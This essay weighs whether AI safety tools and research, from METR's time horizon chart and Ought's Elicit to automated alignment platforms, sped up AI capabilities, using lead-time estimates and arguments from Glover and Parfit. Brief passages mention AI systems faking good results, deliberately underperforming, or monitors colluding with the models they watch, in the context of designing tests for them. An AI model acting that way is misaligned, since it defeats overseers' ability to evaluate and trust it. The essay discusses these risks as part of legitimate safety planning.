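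An employee of a frontier lab agreed that METR's chart was not driving the lab's work, and said the lab cared about long tasks and AI research for reasons unrelated to METR's benchmark. The employee also thought that outsiders exaggerate how much labs care about benchmarks, because ordinary users don't choose a chatbot by its scores. This is one person's account, and companies cite SWE-bench Verified in their announcements, which shows that they care at least about appearing to lead. But the account is firsthand, and the critic who suspected that labs were trying to score higher on METR's chart offered no evidence.

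### What the timing shows

METR published the chart on 19 March 2025, so it cannot have influenced Claude 3.7 Sonnet or any earlier model, as a commenter pointed out in reply to the critic. The faster growth had also started by then. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a METR researcher, recalls that a colleague's first version of the graph, made in December 2024 with only that year's models, showed a doubling time of four months. METR added the older models later.

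The data since publication are less clear. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated a doubling time of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for the first part of 2025. But METR's first graph showed a doubling time of about 120 days for 2024, so the two estimates for that year differ by more than the apparent acceleration after publication. If the chart had made progress 5% faster, the doubling time would have fallen from 120 days to 114, a change too small to detect in these data.

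The expansion of reinforcement learning could also explain a faster trend without influence from METR. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets and can no longer expand so quickly.

The commenter went further and compared the trend to a law of physics that does not depend on anybody's will. That comparison is too strong because people decide how much computing power to buy, even though its relationship to capability may be predictable. Rein thinks the trend is more like an economic model in which competing firms put in as many resources as they can. If so, a chart that encourages investment could make the trend steeper.

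So far, AI companies have run ahead of the schedule implied by the published trend. Sequoia relied on a doubling time of about seven months. Cotra allowed for somewhat faster growth and guessed in January 2026 that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours in February. The companies are evidently not holding back to stay on METR's original line. The line could still work as a minimum that no company wants to fall below, as Moore's law did for chip companies, but AI companies have been well above it.

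### How much difference the chart made to investment

Nobody has measured how much extra investment the chart caused. If it raised total investment in AI by 0.5% for a year, which would be a large effect for a single chart, the field would receive an extra 1.8 days' worth of investment. If each extra dollar buys 40% as much progress as the average dollar, powerful AI would arrive about 0.7 days sooner. That is a larger speedup than SWE-bench Verified's cleaner tasks could plausibly produce, and it could happen even if no developer used METR's tasks or code.

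Some of this money would have gone into AI anyway. Investors could see that coding agents were improving and that customers were paying for them, and they could cite many other rising benchmark scores. But an investor can infer little about future progress from a score of 80% on a coding benchmark. METR's chart has a simple unit and a straight line that is easy to extend, so it may be more persuasive than the alternatives, even to people who already have most of the information.

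METR probably published its chart at least a year before anyone else would have published an equivalent. Richard Ngo, Joe Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra had all suggested measuring AI by the tasks it can do, ranked by how long they take humans, or something similar, but no company or university had done this on METR's scale. The human attempts alone would have cost about $250,000 at $100 an hour, and METR also had to build many of the tasks. A frontier lab could easily have afforded this, but it had little reason to publish a chart of its competitors' progress, and readers might not have trusted the result.

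The defence that somebody else would have built it is therefore weaker for the time horizon than for SWE-bench Verified. METR's researcher argued instead that the labs already knew what the chart would show, while the public did not. If so, the chart's benefits depend on people having learned something new from it. Those people may have included investors, who knew less than the labs and could respond faster than governments.

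## Research assistants: from Ought's Elicit to automated safety research

A research assistant could speed up AI development more directly than harnesses and task suites, because it does part of the developers' work rather than helping them check it. The nonprofit Ought began building one for safety reasons in 2021, about three years before Google and OpenAI released theirs.

### Why Ought wanted AI to work in small steps

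In April 2022, Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* described two ways of building an AI system. In an outcome-based system, developers judge only the final result and train every part of the system to improve it. In a process-based system, they break the task into steps that people can understand and judge each step.

Suppose someone wants to know whether a medical trial was double-blind, meaning that neither the patients nor the doctors knew who was getting the real treatment. An outcome-based system is trained to go straight from the whole paper to "yes" or "no". In a question session in August 2022, Ought described splitting the question up until a small model only has to decide whether one paragraph mentions a placebo, which a person can check in seconds.

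Ought worried that, for an advanced system trained on outcomes, faking a good result would eventually be easier than producing one. It also expected process-based systems to be more useful for decisions whose results take decades to appear, because developers can't train on results they don't have yet. And it thought switching would be hard once developers had built everything around one approach, particularly the outcome-based one.

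Others could have promoted this idea without Ought. The post says it contains "almost no new ideas" and gives most of the credit to Paul Christiano and to Jon Uesato, a DeepMind researcher. Ought's more distinctive contribution was software that put the idea into practice.

### The Interactive Composition Explorer

The Interactive Composition Explorer, or ICE, is an open-source Python library for programs made up of many calls to a language model. Ought's *Factored Cognition Primer* calls such programs recipes and teaches readers how to write them. According to the package documentation, *Interactive Composition Explorer*, ICE can run the calls in parallel, and people can do some or all of the steps in place of the model. It also records each function's inputs and outputs, which developers can inspect in a browser.

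*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) explains how Ought used these records. One recipe described the placebo in a medical trial. A simple version looks for the most relevant section of the paper and then asks the model what the placebo was. If the answer is wrong, a developer can open the record and see whether the program picked the wrong section or misread the right one. The developer then fixes that step, perhaps by listing the paper's experiments first and asking about each separately, and runs the test again.

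This method raised accuracy from 25% to 65% on papers the team had set aside for testing. Accuracy also rose from 53% to 70% in checking whether patients had stuck to a treatment, and from 38% to 69% in answering questions about language-processing papers. These figures compare refined recipes with simpler ones, so they don't show how much ICE itself helped.

Ecosyste.ms' *Interactive Composition Explorer* dates ICE's repository to 16 September 2022. Ought announced the library twelve days later in *A Library and Tutorial for Factored Cognition with Language Models* (2022). Within about a month, Harrison Chase had published the first code for LangChain, which became far more popular for writing the same kind of program. In *Reflections on Three Years of Building LangChain*, Chase (2025) traces it to meetups where early developers kept using the same few patterns, which he collected into a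 package of perhaps 800 lines. Reppert and colleagues also list other tools from 2022 for combining model calls, including Dust and PromptChainer. Several people evidently had the basic idea at about the same time.

The tracing feature, which shows developers what happened at each step, has a closer connection to Ought. LangChain added its own version on 29 January 2023, four months after Ought announced ICE. LangChain's *Tracing* (2023) praises the "great work" already done on the problem and gives two examples, ICE and the third-party program *langchain-visualizer*, which adapts ICE's display for LangChain. So the LangChain team knew about ICE, and their users could already use part of Ought's code. The team also had its own reasons to build tracing, because long chains of calls are hard to debug. Chase remembers unreliable output as developers' biggest problem, and in the summer of 2023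 LangChain began testing LangSmith, a commercial product to address it.

Few people seem to have used ICE directly. It had 549 stars on GitHub in 2025, the year LangChain reached 80 million downloads a month. Suppose ICE had a lead of 123 days (L), applied to 2% of frontier research (a), made that work 10% more productive than the next-best tool (g) and reached 1% of frontier effort (u). With e at 0.5, the formula L × a × g × u × e gives a speedup of less than two minutes. If ICE also brought LangChain's tracing forward by a month, and that tracing reached a tenth of frontier effort, the field gained about four more minutes.

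### Elicit

Ought applied the same approach to a product for researchers. In 2022 a user could ask Elicit a question such as how caffeine affects longevity. According to Ought's *Elicit*, the software combined about ten smaller tasks. It ranked papers by how likely they were to answer the question, including papers that shared no keywords with it. It then reduced each of the most relevant abstracts to a one-sentence answer. Other steps identified randomised trials, extracted details such as the sample and the outcome, and searched the papers that cited a study for criticism of its methods.

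Getting the individual steps right took a lot of work. When Ought gave GPT-3 a few examples of good summaries, the model's answers were often irrelevant or hard to understand, and some made claims not in the abstract. Retraining it on increasingly good examples reduced misrepresentations to about 10%, which Ought still considered unacceptable.

Elicit had about 1,500 monthly users in April 2022 and about 10,000 by August. At least 8% of the April users had ties to effective altruism or the rationality community, where interest in AI safety is common, so safety researchers were probably a small minority. The tool worked best for questions about how one thing affects another, as in medicine or economics. One commenter found it "far more useful for general ML/capabilities stuff than alignment", because it did not seem to search the forums where much alignment research appears.

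Someone at the August question session asked whether Elicit would speed up research on more capable AI. Ought said of misuse in general that it could monitor and restrict how people used the tool. That might work against someone planning a weapon, but a search for papers on efficient training looks the same whether a safety researcher or a lab's product team makes it.

In September 2023 Ought turned Elicit into a separate company and transferred most of its staff there. According to Ought (2023), an independent board made up of Christiano, Owen Cotton-Barratt and the safety researcher Owain Evans decided to sell the intellectual property, and Ought kept a stake in the company. By then Elicit had more than 200,000 monthly users, some of them at OpenAI, and had raised $9 million from investors including Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. A tool built with a safety motive had reached at least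 one frontier lab, though Ought's announcement does not describe what OpenAI's staff used it for.

Users estimated that Elicit saved them one to two hours a week. METR's first trial showed how unreliable such estimates can be, but they are useful for a generous calculation. In a 40-hour week, 1.5 hours is 3.75%, which can stand in for a × g. If researchers responsible for 5% of frontier effort saved that much, Elicit had a one-year lead, and e is 0.5, then Elicit moved the frontier forward by about eight hours. With a three-year lead, the figure would be about a day.

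### How the labs arrived at deep research

Google released Deep Research in December 2024. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) announced a product with the same name on 2 February, nearly three years after Ought described Elicit. OpenAI's version searches the web for 5 to 30 minutes and then writes a report with citations. The 2022 version of Elicit did much less, and a tool closer to it would have been easier to build than Deep Research, so three years probably overestimates Elicit's lead. Someone at the question session said that many start-ups had tried to build research assistants, going back to IBM's Watson.

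Early Elicit was largely a collection of models joined together, whereas OpenAI trained the deep research model end to end, using reinforcement learning on difficult browsing tasks. According to OpenAI, another model graded the responses during training by comparing them with a correct answer or a list of criteria. In an interview with Sequoia Capital, the deep research team argued that optimising directly for the desired outcome works much better than trying to "glue together models" that nobody has trained for the whole task.

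*How OpenAI Built its Groundbreaking Deep Research Product ft. Isa Fulford*, from Inference by Sequoia, traces deep research to OpenAI's own progress with reinforcement learning and reasoning models. OpenAI had also tried something similar in 2021 with WebGPT, its web-browsing system. Elicit may have shown that researchers wanted such a tool, but this history is good evidence that OpenAI would have made deep research without Ought.

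Reppert and colleagues had predicted this result in January 2023. They wrote that process supervision was ahead because models were too weak to do complex tasks in one go, but that outcome-based training would "eventually crush" it unless somebody built infrastructure that could scale. Ought failed to prevent that, at least for research assistants. Its limited influence on the labs is reassuring for anyone worried about acceleration, but it also means Ought did not achieve its main safety goal. It had wanted others to adopt its approach out of self-interest.

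Supervising steps did have some value for capabilities, as Ought expected when it wrote that its approach was better for reasoning in the short run and for alignment in the long run. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), OpenAI researchers trained reward models on up to 200 solutions per maths problem. Feedback on every step worked significantly better than feedback on the final answer, however many solutions they used. The researchers did not need Ought for this idea, since Christiano had written about it in 2016 and Uesato's team at DeepMind had compared the two kinds of feedback on maths problems in 2022.

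The advantage may also have depended on the training methods of the time. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, if the training data cover enough of the possible behaviour, learning from outcomes is not fundamentally harder than learning from steps. The amounts of data required differ by at most a factor that is polynomial in the number of steps.

### Hobbhahn's pipelines

Elicit mainly helped with reading. By April 2025, models could also write code and run experiments, and Marius Hobbhahn proposed using them for as much safety work as possible. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* distinguishes between automating a pipeline and automating research. A pipeline is a process that people have already designed, which the AI carries out with small adjustments. In automated research, the AI also comes up with the ideas. Hobbhahn thought many safety pipelines were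 ready for automation, but was much more sceptical about automating research.

For evaluations, models would first write complex test environments as well as simple questions. Later, agents might maintain a million test scenarios around the clock while people decided which dangers to test for, and eventually the agents would make those decisions too. For research, Hobbhahn described a progression from agents that could do well-defined 30-minute projects but had mostly useless ideas to agents that could do projects lasting months and had ideas as good as a top researcher's.

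Hobbhahn wanted safety teams to build pipelines that could take any new model, just as the code editor Cursor improves on the day a stronger model comes out. In one example, a team prepares tests before a new model arrives. The tests check whether the model deliberately underperforms, whether it is badly misaligned, and whether a monitor (a model that reads another model's actions and flags suspicious ones) would collude with it. The team runs the tests when the model arrives. If the results are good enough, the model can immediately start work the team has already set up, such as looking for weaknesses in other models, while a trusted monitor watches it.

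Hobbhahn expected AI systems as good as the best safety researchers to make almost all of this preparation obsolete, or "bitter-lessoned", a reference to an essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Sutton argued that general methods with more computing power repeatedly outperform methods that rely on human expertise. Hobbhahn still considered the work worthwhile if it gave safety a head start of a few months or years, so that each generation of AI could help make the next one safer. By the same reasoning, any acceleration of capabilities would be temporary, because stronger models would soon make the pipeline unnecessary.

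Some of the pipelines would be easy to repurpose. Hobbhahn notes that, with slight changes, the evaluation pipeline could produce environments for safety training. A company could change it to produce programming environments instead. But Hobbhahn guesses that most AI developers already have plug-in pipelines for capabilities, such as one that uses each large new model to train a smaller, almost equally capable one. If so, safety groups would be catching up with what the labs already do.

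### Should outsiders build research automation?

Jacques Thibodeau, an independent safety researcher, replied that he and others were already trying to build an organisation for this. He had kept an earlier proposal private because it could be used to advance AI capabilities. A commenter asked whether a new organisation would achieve more than a team inside a major lab.

Thibodeau answered that outside groups already work on evaluations and interpretability even though the labs do too. He liked the idea of automating alignment research in a place with no team training frontier models "down the hall". He added that an outside organisation could help every safety group, while labs would probably not put much effort into automating other people's research plans.

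The commenter thought that automation depends more on frontier models, computing power and tools than evaluations and interpretability do, so people who wanted to work on it might do better to join a lab. Thibodeau replied that grantmakers, governments and cloud companies could supply the computing power, and that outsiders got access to new models early enough. He saw infrastructure as the main obstacle, since it could take more than two years to build. He thought that outsiders working together could make current models as good as the next generation or better, and that their automated researchers might even outperform those of the labs' safety teams because of better scaffolds.

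If Thibodeau is right about the next generation, the infrastructure is very hard to replace and labs would want it for capabilities. If he is wrong, both the risk and the benefit to safety are smaller. Suppose the infrastructure has a six-month lead and applies to 40% of research, and labs doing half of frontier research adopt it. With e at 0.5, powerful AI arrives 4.5 days sooner if the infrastructure makes the work it applies to 25% more productive than the labs' own tools would, and about four hours sooner if the gain is only 1%. A safety researcher who can already use the labs' tools also gains 25% in the first case and 1% in the second.

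Keeping the infrastructure private could separate the benefit from the risk. If only safety researchers can use it, u is zero for frontier development and g stays the same for safety work. But a private tool reaches fewer safety researchers, and a rival can rebuild a good scaffold from a short description of how it works.

The benefit and the risk can also differ if safety researchers have worse alternatives than the labs do. A lab can pay engineers to build internal tools, while an independent researcher has to use whatever is for sale or free. An outside tool that only matched the labs' internal ones would then help safety research without adding to the labs' capabilities work. This claim is weaker than Thibodeau's, and it is easier to believe after METR's comparisons, in which good scaffolds mostly performed about equally well. The gap in access to tools became less important as labs started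 selling their scaffolds to everyone.

Another commenter worried that if people automated experiments on alignment without also automating its theoretical foundations, they would probably set off self-improving AI before they had a theory of how to keep it safe. The commenter considered automated interpretability potentially useful but particularly risky for this reason. In this scenario, succeeding at the wrong kind of safety research causes the harm, even if no lab ever takes the code.

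### "The labs are automating everything anyway"

Supporters of automated alignment sometimes reply that the labs are already automating their own research as fast as they can, so an outside tool would add little to capabilities. METR's assessment of Anthropic supports the premise, since METR attributes most of the company's recent acceleration to AI. Labs also have the models, the computing power and a strong commercial motive to do this.

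But a company working at full speed can still benefit from an outsider's good idea. xAI, for example, built its internal auditing tool from Petri instead of writing one from scratch. The reply also doesn't cover developers behind the frontier, who may have far fewer engineers for such work.

The argument is also awkward for the people who make it, because if the labs' tools are so good that outside ones add little to capabilities, safety researchers can buy the labs' tools and have less need for an outside platform. Outside work is then easiest to justify on the parts that labs have less reason to build. Hobbhahn suggests that researchers write up well-defined safety projects in advance and develop measures of success that a dishonest AI would find hard to game. The project descriptions would be of little use to a team trying to improve a model's programming, but the measures might be more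 useful, since companies don't want their models to cheat on programming tests either.

### What safety groups built in 2025 and 2026

Thibodeau and Ronak Mehta, a machine learning researcher, founded Coordinal Research to build the kind of platform Thibodeau had described. In its 2025 funding appeal, Coordinal presented two tools. Seed would help a researcher turn an idea into a detailed plan and starting code. A separate scaffold would take a plan, read the background literature, write the software, run the experiments and produce a report, for roughly $100 per project. The founders planned to publish the findings and code the system generated, but to keep the core infrastructure private and give access only to vetted alignment researchers.

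The company raised $125,000. Thibodeau left in October 2025, and in early 2026 Mehta tested the scaffold on RE-Bench, METR's set of seven tasks in AI research engineering. The average score with Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 0.547 to 1.624 in about a month, with about $30,000 of computing. A score of 1 matches METR's reference solution. By then, newer models had matched or beaten that result.

This gives Thibodeau some support, because a better scaffold made an old model perform about as well as newer ones. But part of the improvement came from repairing the scaffold's connection to the benchmark, and Mehta tuned the scaffold on the same seven tasks that produced the score. The test also shows how hard it is to keep the two purposes apart. To demonstrate that it could automate safety research, Coordinal had to get better at general AI research, which is what a frontier lab would want.

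Coordinal probably didn't speed up capabilities much. Its infrastructure was private, and when Mehta showed the app to a friend in February 2026, the friend couldn't work out how to use it. Mehta wound the company down soon afterwards. Claude Code had overtaken an early version of Coordinal's scaffold, and a tool for managing several agents had become more or less a standard feature of Claude Code. Mehta concluded that labs and the makers of large agent frameworks build most tools of this kind by default, and do it faster than a small outside group can. One company's failure is limited evidence, particularly as Coordinal was short of money and changed direction several times. But equivalent tools arrived while Coordinal was still working on its own version, so its lead time was close to zero.

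A much larger attempt began in June 2026, when researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and the research group Timaeus announced a nonprofit called Sequent (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 461*), since renamed Resolution. Its head is Geoffrey Irving, who led OpenAI's first RLHF work on language models. Resolution wants to raise $100–150 million at first and employ 40 to 80 people within two years. Much of the money would pay for running AI models on alignment research that combines mathematical theory with experiments. The founders argue that theory makes automation more reliable, because a false result has to get past both a proof and an experiment.

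Resolution does not plan to compete with the labs' scaffolds. It expects much of its early work to be "mundane", such as instructions for Codex and Claude Code and tools that let one company's model check its work against another's. A lab could easily write most of this itself, so this work probably adds little to capabilities research. The ideas from Resolution's research may add more, because a better understanding of how neural networks learn, which is one of its goals, could help people train more capable models as well as safer ones. Resolution intends to publish quickly and openly by default, after checking each piece of work for possible misuse.

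Resolution's founders also considered joining a lab, which would have given them better access to models. They stayed outside partly because they think the labs' safety research is concentrated on too few approaches, and partly because they might need to warn the public that alignment is not working. They are less confident than Thibodeau was about getting the latest models. Labs now withhold some of their best models for long periods, and may refuse to share them with an outside group that lacks strong security. Resolution would like to share its automation software with other safety groups, but has not worked out how to do that while meeting the security demands that might come with access to those models.

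## Objections that remain even if each tool is replaceable

Coordinal's scaffold hardly sped up capabilities or helped safety research, because Claude Code soon did the same job. Some critics generalize from this pattern and object that whatever excuses a tool's harm also cancels its benefit. Others accept that each tool is replaceable but object to the conclusion people draw from it.

### The dilemma

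In the debate over RLHF, a commenter told Paul Christiano that his work had done no good. The commenter argued that the work was neutral if people who didn't care about alignment would have done it anyway, and harmful if they wouldn't have, because it made AI more capable.

This argument depends on two premises that Christiano rejected. The first is that a method either would have been developed anyway or would not, which ignores the possibility that others would have developed it later or less well. The second is that any speedup of capabilities outweighs whatever the work does for safety. Christiano answered that doing things sooner and differently matters, and that in most of science and engineering this is the main effect any work has. He added that if RLHF did speed up capabilities, that harm had to be weighed against the benefits.

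His reply has a drawback, because if getting a tool six months early helps safety researchers, it may help the labs too. Applying the formula L × a × g × u × e to each field separately shows when safety benefits on balance. Suppose powerful AI would have arrived in T days without the tool. With it, AI arrives C days sooner, but safety researchers get S extra days' worth of work done before then. In total, they do as much research as they would have done in T − C + S days without the tool, which is an improvement if S is larger than C.

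A tool that helps both fields equally makes S equal to C, so safety research gets as far as it would have without the tool. The dilemma therefore overstates the harm to research, even for a tool that nobody else would have built. But the tool doesn't make legislators work faster, so they lose C days.

S can be much larger than C if labs have a good substitute and safety groups do not. The numbers below are for an imaginary harness.

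| Factor | Frontier labs | Safety groups |
|---|---|---|
| L, lead time | 30 days | 365 days |
| a, share of research touched | 5% | 20% |
| g, net gain | 2% | 15% |
| u, adoption | 20% | 50% |
| e, labour into progress | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Time gained | 4 minutes | 2.7 days |

The labs would have finished their own harness, almost as good, a month later, while the safety groups would have waited a year for somebody to publish one. The benefits can also differ because of timing, as with RLHF, which researchers could study years before companies had a product to use it in.

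Small developers of open models may also lack a substitute for a tool made by safety researchers, so the tool can help them catch up, as EleutherAI's harness probably did.

Some people apply the first half of the dilemma to the whole field. One commenter, writing as an outsider, argued that companies would have done much of the same safety work anyway because customers don't want a black box. They suspected that effective altruists would have achieved more by sticking to malaria nets and animal welfare. Anyone who defends the whole field by saying AI would have developed much the same without it needs an answer to this objection.

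### Why replacement is usually partial

The literature on career choice suggests that most tools fall between the two halves of the dilemma. 80,000 Hours sometimes told its early readers that the direct effect of taking a job was typically close to zero, because somebody else would have taken it. Its 2015 correction gives several reasons to expect a larger effect, including that the person who would have taken the job goes to work elsewhere.

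If a team abandons its own evaluation harness in favor of a safety group's, its engineers do something else with their time. At a frontier lab they might go back to making models more capable, while at METR they would do more safety research. So even a perfectly replaceable tool has some effect, which depends on who would have built the replacement.

Economists study replacement by estimating elasticities, as Effective Altruism Concepts notes. In the textbook model, one more person who wants a certain kind of job pushes wages down slightly. A few other workers leave and employers hire a few more, so total employment rises by

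D / (D + S)

When wages fall by 1%, employers' demand for workers rises by D% and the supply of workers shrinks by S%. If D and S are equal, the newcomer adds half a worker. The newcomer adds nothing only in extreme cases, such as when employers want a fixed number of workers whatever the wage. Free software has no wage to adjust, but a new harness will similarly discourage only some rival developers.

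80,000 Hours also stopped accepting replaceability as an excuse for harmful work. Most non-consequentialist theories say that you shouldn't harm people even if they will suffer the same harm anyway, so it is still wrong to shoot someone just before a hitman does. This comparison applies to tools loosely at best, because a harness has a legitimate purpose and any harm it does is indirect. The charity's argument that doing something harmful may encourage others to do it too is more relevant. When a respected safety group publishes a scaffold, the next group will find it easier to justify doing the same.

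In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo (2026), a former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher, quotes Geoffrey Irving as saying that technical safety work in labs also speeds up AI. Irving thought the arguments for doing it anyway were correct in many cases, but "uneasy to live in day to day".

### One tool, one organisation or the whole field

Suppose three safety groups are writing the same kind of scaffold. The first releases its version in January, the second would have been ready in April and the third in June. No company would have published an equivalent until 18 months after the January release. The first group's lead is three months, and the other two have none because the tool already exists when they finish. Together the three groups made the tool available 18 months earlier, so adding up their individual leads misses 15 of those months. This differs from the RLHF dispute, where individual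 effects could add up to more than the total.

The group objection is that each builder may be replaceable while safety researchers together are not. It requires that the likely replacements come from other safety groups and that companies be much slower. Inspect and Vivaria fit that description fairly well, but Coordinal does not, because a company overtook it. The objection also depends on the philosophical premise that people are responsible for what they do together even if none of them makes a difference alone.

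In "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover examines the opposite view. He observes that the argument "if I don't do it, someone else will" is very hard to challenge if only consequences count. One of his examples is a job in a chemical weapons laboratory that somebody else would take. According to *Making No Difference* (2021), Pomona College course notes on the essay, Glover accepts that an action is not wrong if it truly makes no difference, but thinks people often overlook the difference they make.

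In Glover's best-known example, 100 bandits raid a village and each eats one villager's lunch of 100 beans. A week later they return, and each bandit takes one bean from every plate. Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) quotes Glover's description of them leaving "pleased to have done no harm", since nobody can taste the difference one bean makes. The villagers go just as hungry as they did the first time. Glover concludes that each bandit does a fraction of the total harm, here one lunch, and that this fraction should not be rounded down to zero.

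This is a good reason to take small speedups seriously. A hundred tools that each gain nine hours bring powerful AI forward by more than five weeks. But effects of this kind add up, so estimating each tool's effect separately gives the right total. Glover's principle doesn't recover the 15 missing months, because the second and third groups have no effect once the first has released its scaffold. Glover treats such cases separately, such as an election in which extra votes change nothing once a candidate has a majority.

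Derek Parfit discussed cases like that in the chapter *Five mistakes in moral mathematics* (1984), where he argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. Petersson, in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, describes the second of the five mistakes as thinking that "the only relevant effects are the effects of this particular act". In Parfit's example, two men shoot the same person at the same moment, and either shot alone would have been fatal. Neither makes the victim worse off, given what the other does, but together they kill him. By this reasoning, the three safety groups are jointly responsible for all 18 months.

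Parfit later withdrew this argument. In *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft from 1988, he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to the effects of groups. He distinguished what would be right if we knew all the facts from what is right given what we have reason to believe. The second should guide our decisions, and it depends on probabilities. A man who shoots without knowing about the other gunman has every reason to think he is killing someone. If the two agreed to shoot, each did wrong by agreeing, because this made the other more likely to shoot. And if someone loses nothing by holding back, even a slight chance that enough others will also hold back is reason enough to do so.

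Holding back usually has a downside, so whether a group should do it depends on how likely the others are to hold back too. Suppose the scaffold would bring powerful AI forward by five days, and a safety group would lose the equivalent of half a day by doing without it. The group should hold back if the chance that both other groups will do so is above 10%, since 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. If each of the others has a 30% chance of holding back and they decide independently, the chance that both will is 9%, which is just too low. If they decide together, perhaps because they have the same funder, it could be as high as 30%.

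Parfit also asked whether it matters who or what makes a contribution unnecessary. He imagined adding a pint of water to a cart that will go out to thirsty men in the desert. If the cart is already full, the pint overflows and helps nobody, and it makes no moral difference whether rain or other people filled it. By analogy, a safety group that is certain to be replaced has no more reason to hold back if the replacement is another safety group than if it is a company. In practice, though, another safety group might listen if asked to hold back too.

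Judging people by what their group does has other difficulties. Somebody has to decide who belongs to the group, and Parfit thought the only way to do this was to look at what each person's act would change. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Moral Mathematics*, had already objected that the total effects of a set of acts don't easily show who is responsible for each act. Glover was unimpressed by the question "What if everyone did it?" because the answer depends on how you describe "it". For example, "everyone publishes agent software" sounds worse than "everyone publishes tests for hacking ability", and Inspect arguably counts as both.

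The right unit therefore depends on who is deciding. An engineer choosing between projects controls one person's work, and an organisation controls its own releases. A funder who pays for all three scaffolds causes the full 18 months in the ordinary, individual sense, so the group objection is most useful to funders and people who set the field's norms. Ngo advises individuals to act as if they were deciding for many more people, partly because others copy them. This is sensible advice for influential people, but it exaggerates the effect of a small group that nobody imitates.

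Ngo describes another way for small effects to add up, which he calls a "bottleneck of the gaps". Safety researchers have defended speeding up one input to AI progress, such as algorithms or investment, by assuming that some other input would hold progress back. Suppose labour and computing power are perfect complements and exactly in balance. Raising only one by 10% doesn't speed up research, but raising both by 10% speeds it up by 10%. Two people could therefore each prove that their own work was harmless, even though their combined work sped up research.

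### People who took advanced AI seriously early

Even if thousands of people could build a tool, whether it gets built may depend on the few who see a use for it. Around 2018, few machine learning researchers expected AI to match people at most kinds of thinking within their careers, and people who worried about the risks were heavily overrepresented among those who did. According to the early-builder objection, these people were hard to replace because hardly anyone else was trying to build the same tools.

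Most of the evidence comes from Ngo's history of the leading labs. Shane Legg had given talks warning about advanced AI before he co-founded DeepMind. At OpenAI, Dario Amodei led the scaling up of training for GPT-3, partly on the grounds that safety research needed stronger models, and he later co-founded Anthropic. DeepMind paid relatively little attention to GPT-1 and GPT-2 until Irving arrived from OpenAI and argued for language models. In 2020 Irving and a colleague, Jack Rae, started Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Irving then led development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, recalls expecting Sparrow to fail because the method "seemed too easy".

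DeepMind had the money and skill to build language models, but it was pursuing something else until a safety researcher helped change its direction. This is a strong counterexample to the assumption that any capable company would have done the same work at about the same time. Ngo is a critic of the field with a case to make, but he worked at DeepMind during part of this period. He also rejects the more extreme claim, from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, that the race could only have started at OpenAI, because he thinks it doesn't account for how quickly computing was getting cheaper.

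*Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a reply to Ngo, doubts that safety researchers could have prevented a race. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, Meta's best Llama model was only one point behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet in July 2024, and xAI's Grok 4 had caught up with OpenAI's o3 a year later. Meta is a better example of an outsider than xAI, because Elon Musk had helped to found OpenAI before he founded xAI, while Yann LeCun, who co-founded Meta's AI laboratory, was still unconvinced by the safety arguments in 2024. But even Meta was following a path that GPT-3 and ChatGPT had already shown to work. Its success shows that many companies could keep up by 2024, but it is much weaker evidence of when they would have started by themselves.

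In a more recent exchange about whether early builders are still hard to replace, one commenter argued that safety researchers caused a lot of acceleration because the rest of the field was not thinking about advanced AI. Now that many labs and researchers are, the commenter wrote, one more person persuaded to work on safety should cause much less. The commenter conceded that this was not clear-cut.

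A critic answered that many researchers had adopted the goal only because it had become respectable. The critic argued that people who think for themselves about advanced AI still speed up progress a lot, because they work out what should come next and others follow. The critic believed that Anthropic had caught up from far behind partly because its staff took self-improving AI more seriously than most people at OpenAI and DeepMind. The critic also wanted to count founding a lab as capabilities work, which would greatly increase the safety community's share of the past decade's progress.

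The first commenter had cited a 2021 comment by Beth Barnes, who went on to found METR, as correctly predicting quite a bit of acceleration from safety researchers. The critic replied that Barnes was now underestimating how much METR contributes, but didn't estimate the amount or explain how it happens. METR's scaffolds probably saved the labs less than a day, and so did its time horizon chart, on a fairly generous guess. METR would have to be supplying ideas that labs build their research around to save them weeks. The formula is bad at measuring that kind of influence, so the critic could be right, but nobody has produced good evidence for the claim.

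The tools in earlier sections give each side some support. Coordinal had almost no lead over the labs in 2025 and 2026, as the first commenter would expect. METR's time horizon chart probably led by at least a year, even though it appeared in 2025, when every major lab was already pursuing advanced AI. Software that many people want has become easy to replace, but an unusual idea about what to measure may still be hard to replace.

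### When the prediction makes itself true

Ngo suspects the team behind ChatGPT justified its release by assuming someone else would launch a similar product, though he does not remember their reasoning well. He points out that the most likely "someone else" was another group of safety-motivated researchers using the same justification. He also credits Anthropic with not releasing Claude before ChatGPT came out, so at least one competitor was evidently willing to wait.

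The more general expectation objection is that the prediction can be self-fulfilling. If each group builds a tool only because it expects the others to, the prediction will come true. That doesn't excuse the groups, because they would have held back if they had expected the others to hold back.

In a simple model, whether a tool gets built can depend on what each group expects the other to do. Two groups each value a world without the tool at 10. A group that builds the tool gets 6 whatever the other does. A group that holds back while the other builds gets 4, because the tool exists and it had no say in the design. If q is the chance that the other group holds back, holding back is worth 10q + 4(1 − q), or 4 + 6q, which exceeds 6 when q is above one third. If both groups put q at 30%, both build, as each thought the other probably would. If both put q at 40%, neither builds, even though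 each still thought the other probably would.

Parfit discusses a similar case, in which two people would both choose the better option if they trusted each other to do so. A "credible joker" tells each that the other will choose the worse option, so both choose it. Saying that others will build a tool anyway can have the same effect, even if the speaker is sincere.

The objection weakens quickly as the number of possible builders grows. If five other groups decide independently, holding back is worthwhile only if each of them is at least about 80% likely to hold back too. With 20 other groups, each must be about 95% likely to do so. So many companies want better coding agents that it is correct to expect someone else to build them, and no safety group could change that by being more trusting. That expectation could be self-fulfilling for a tool that only two or three organisations would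 think of making.

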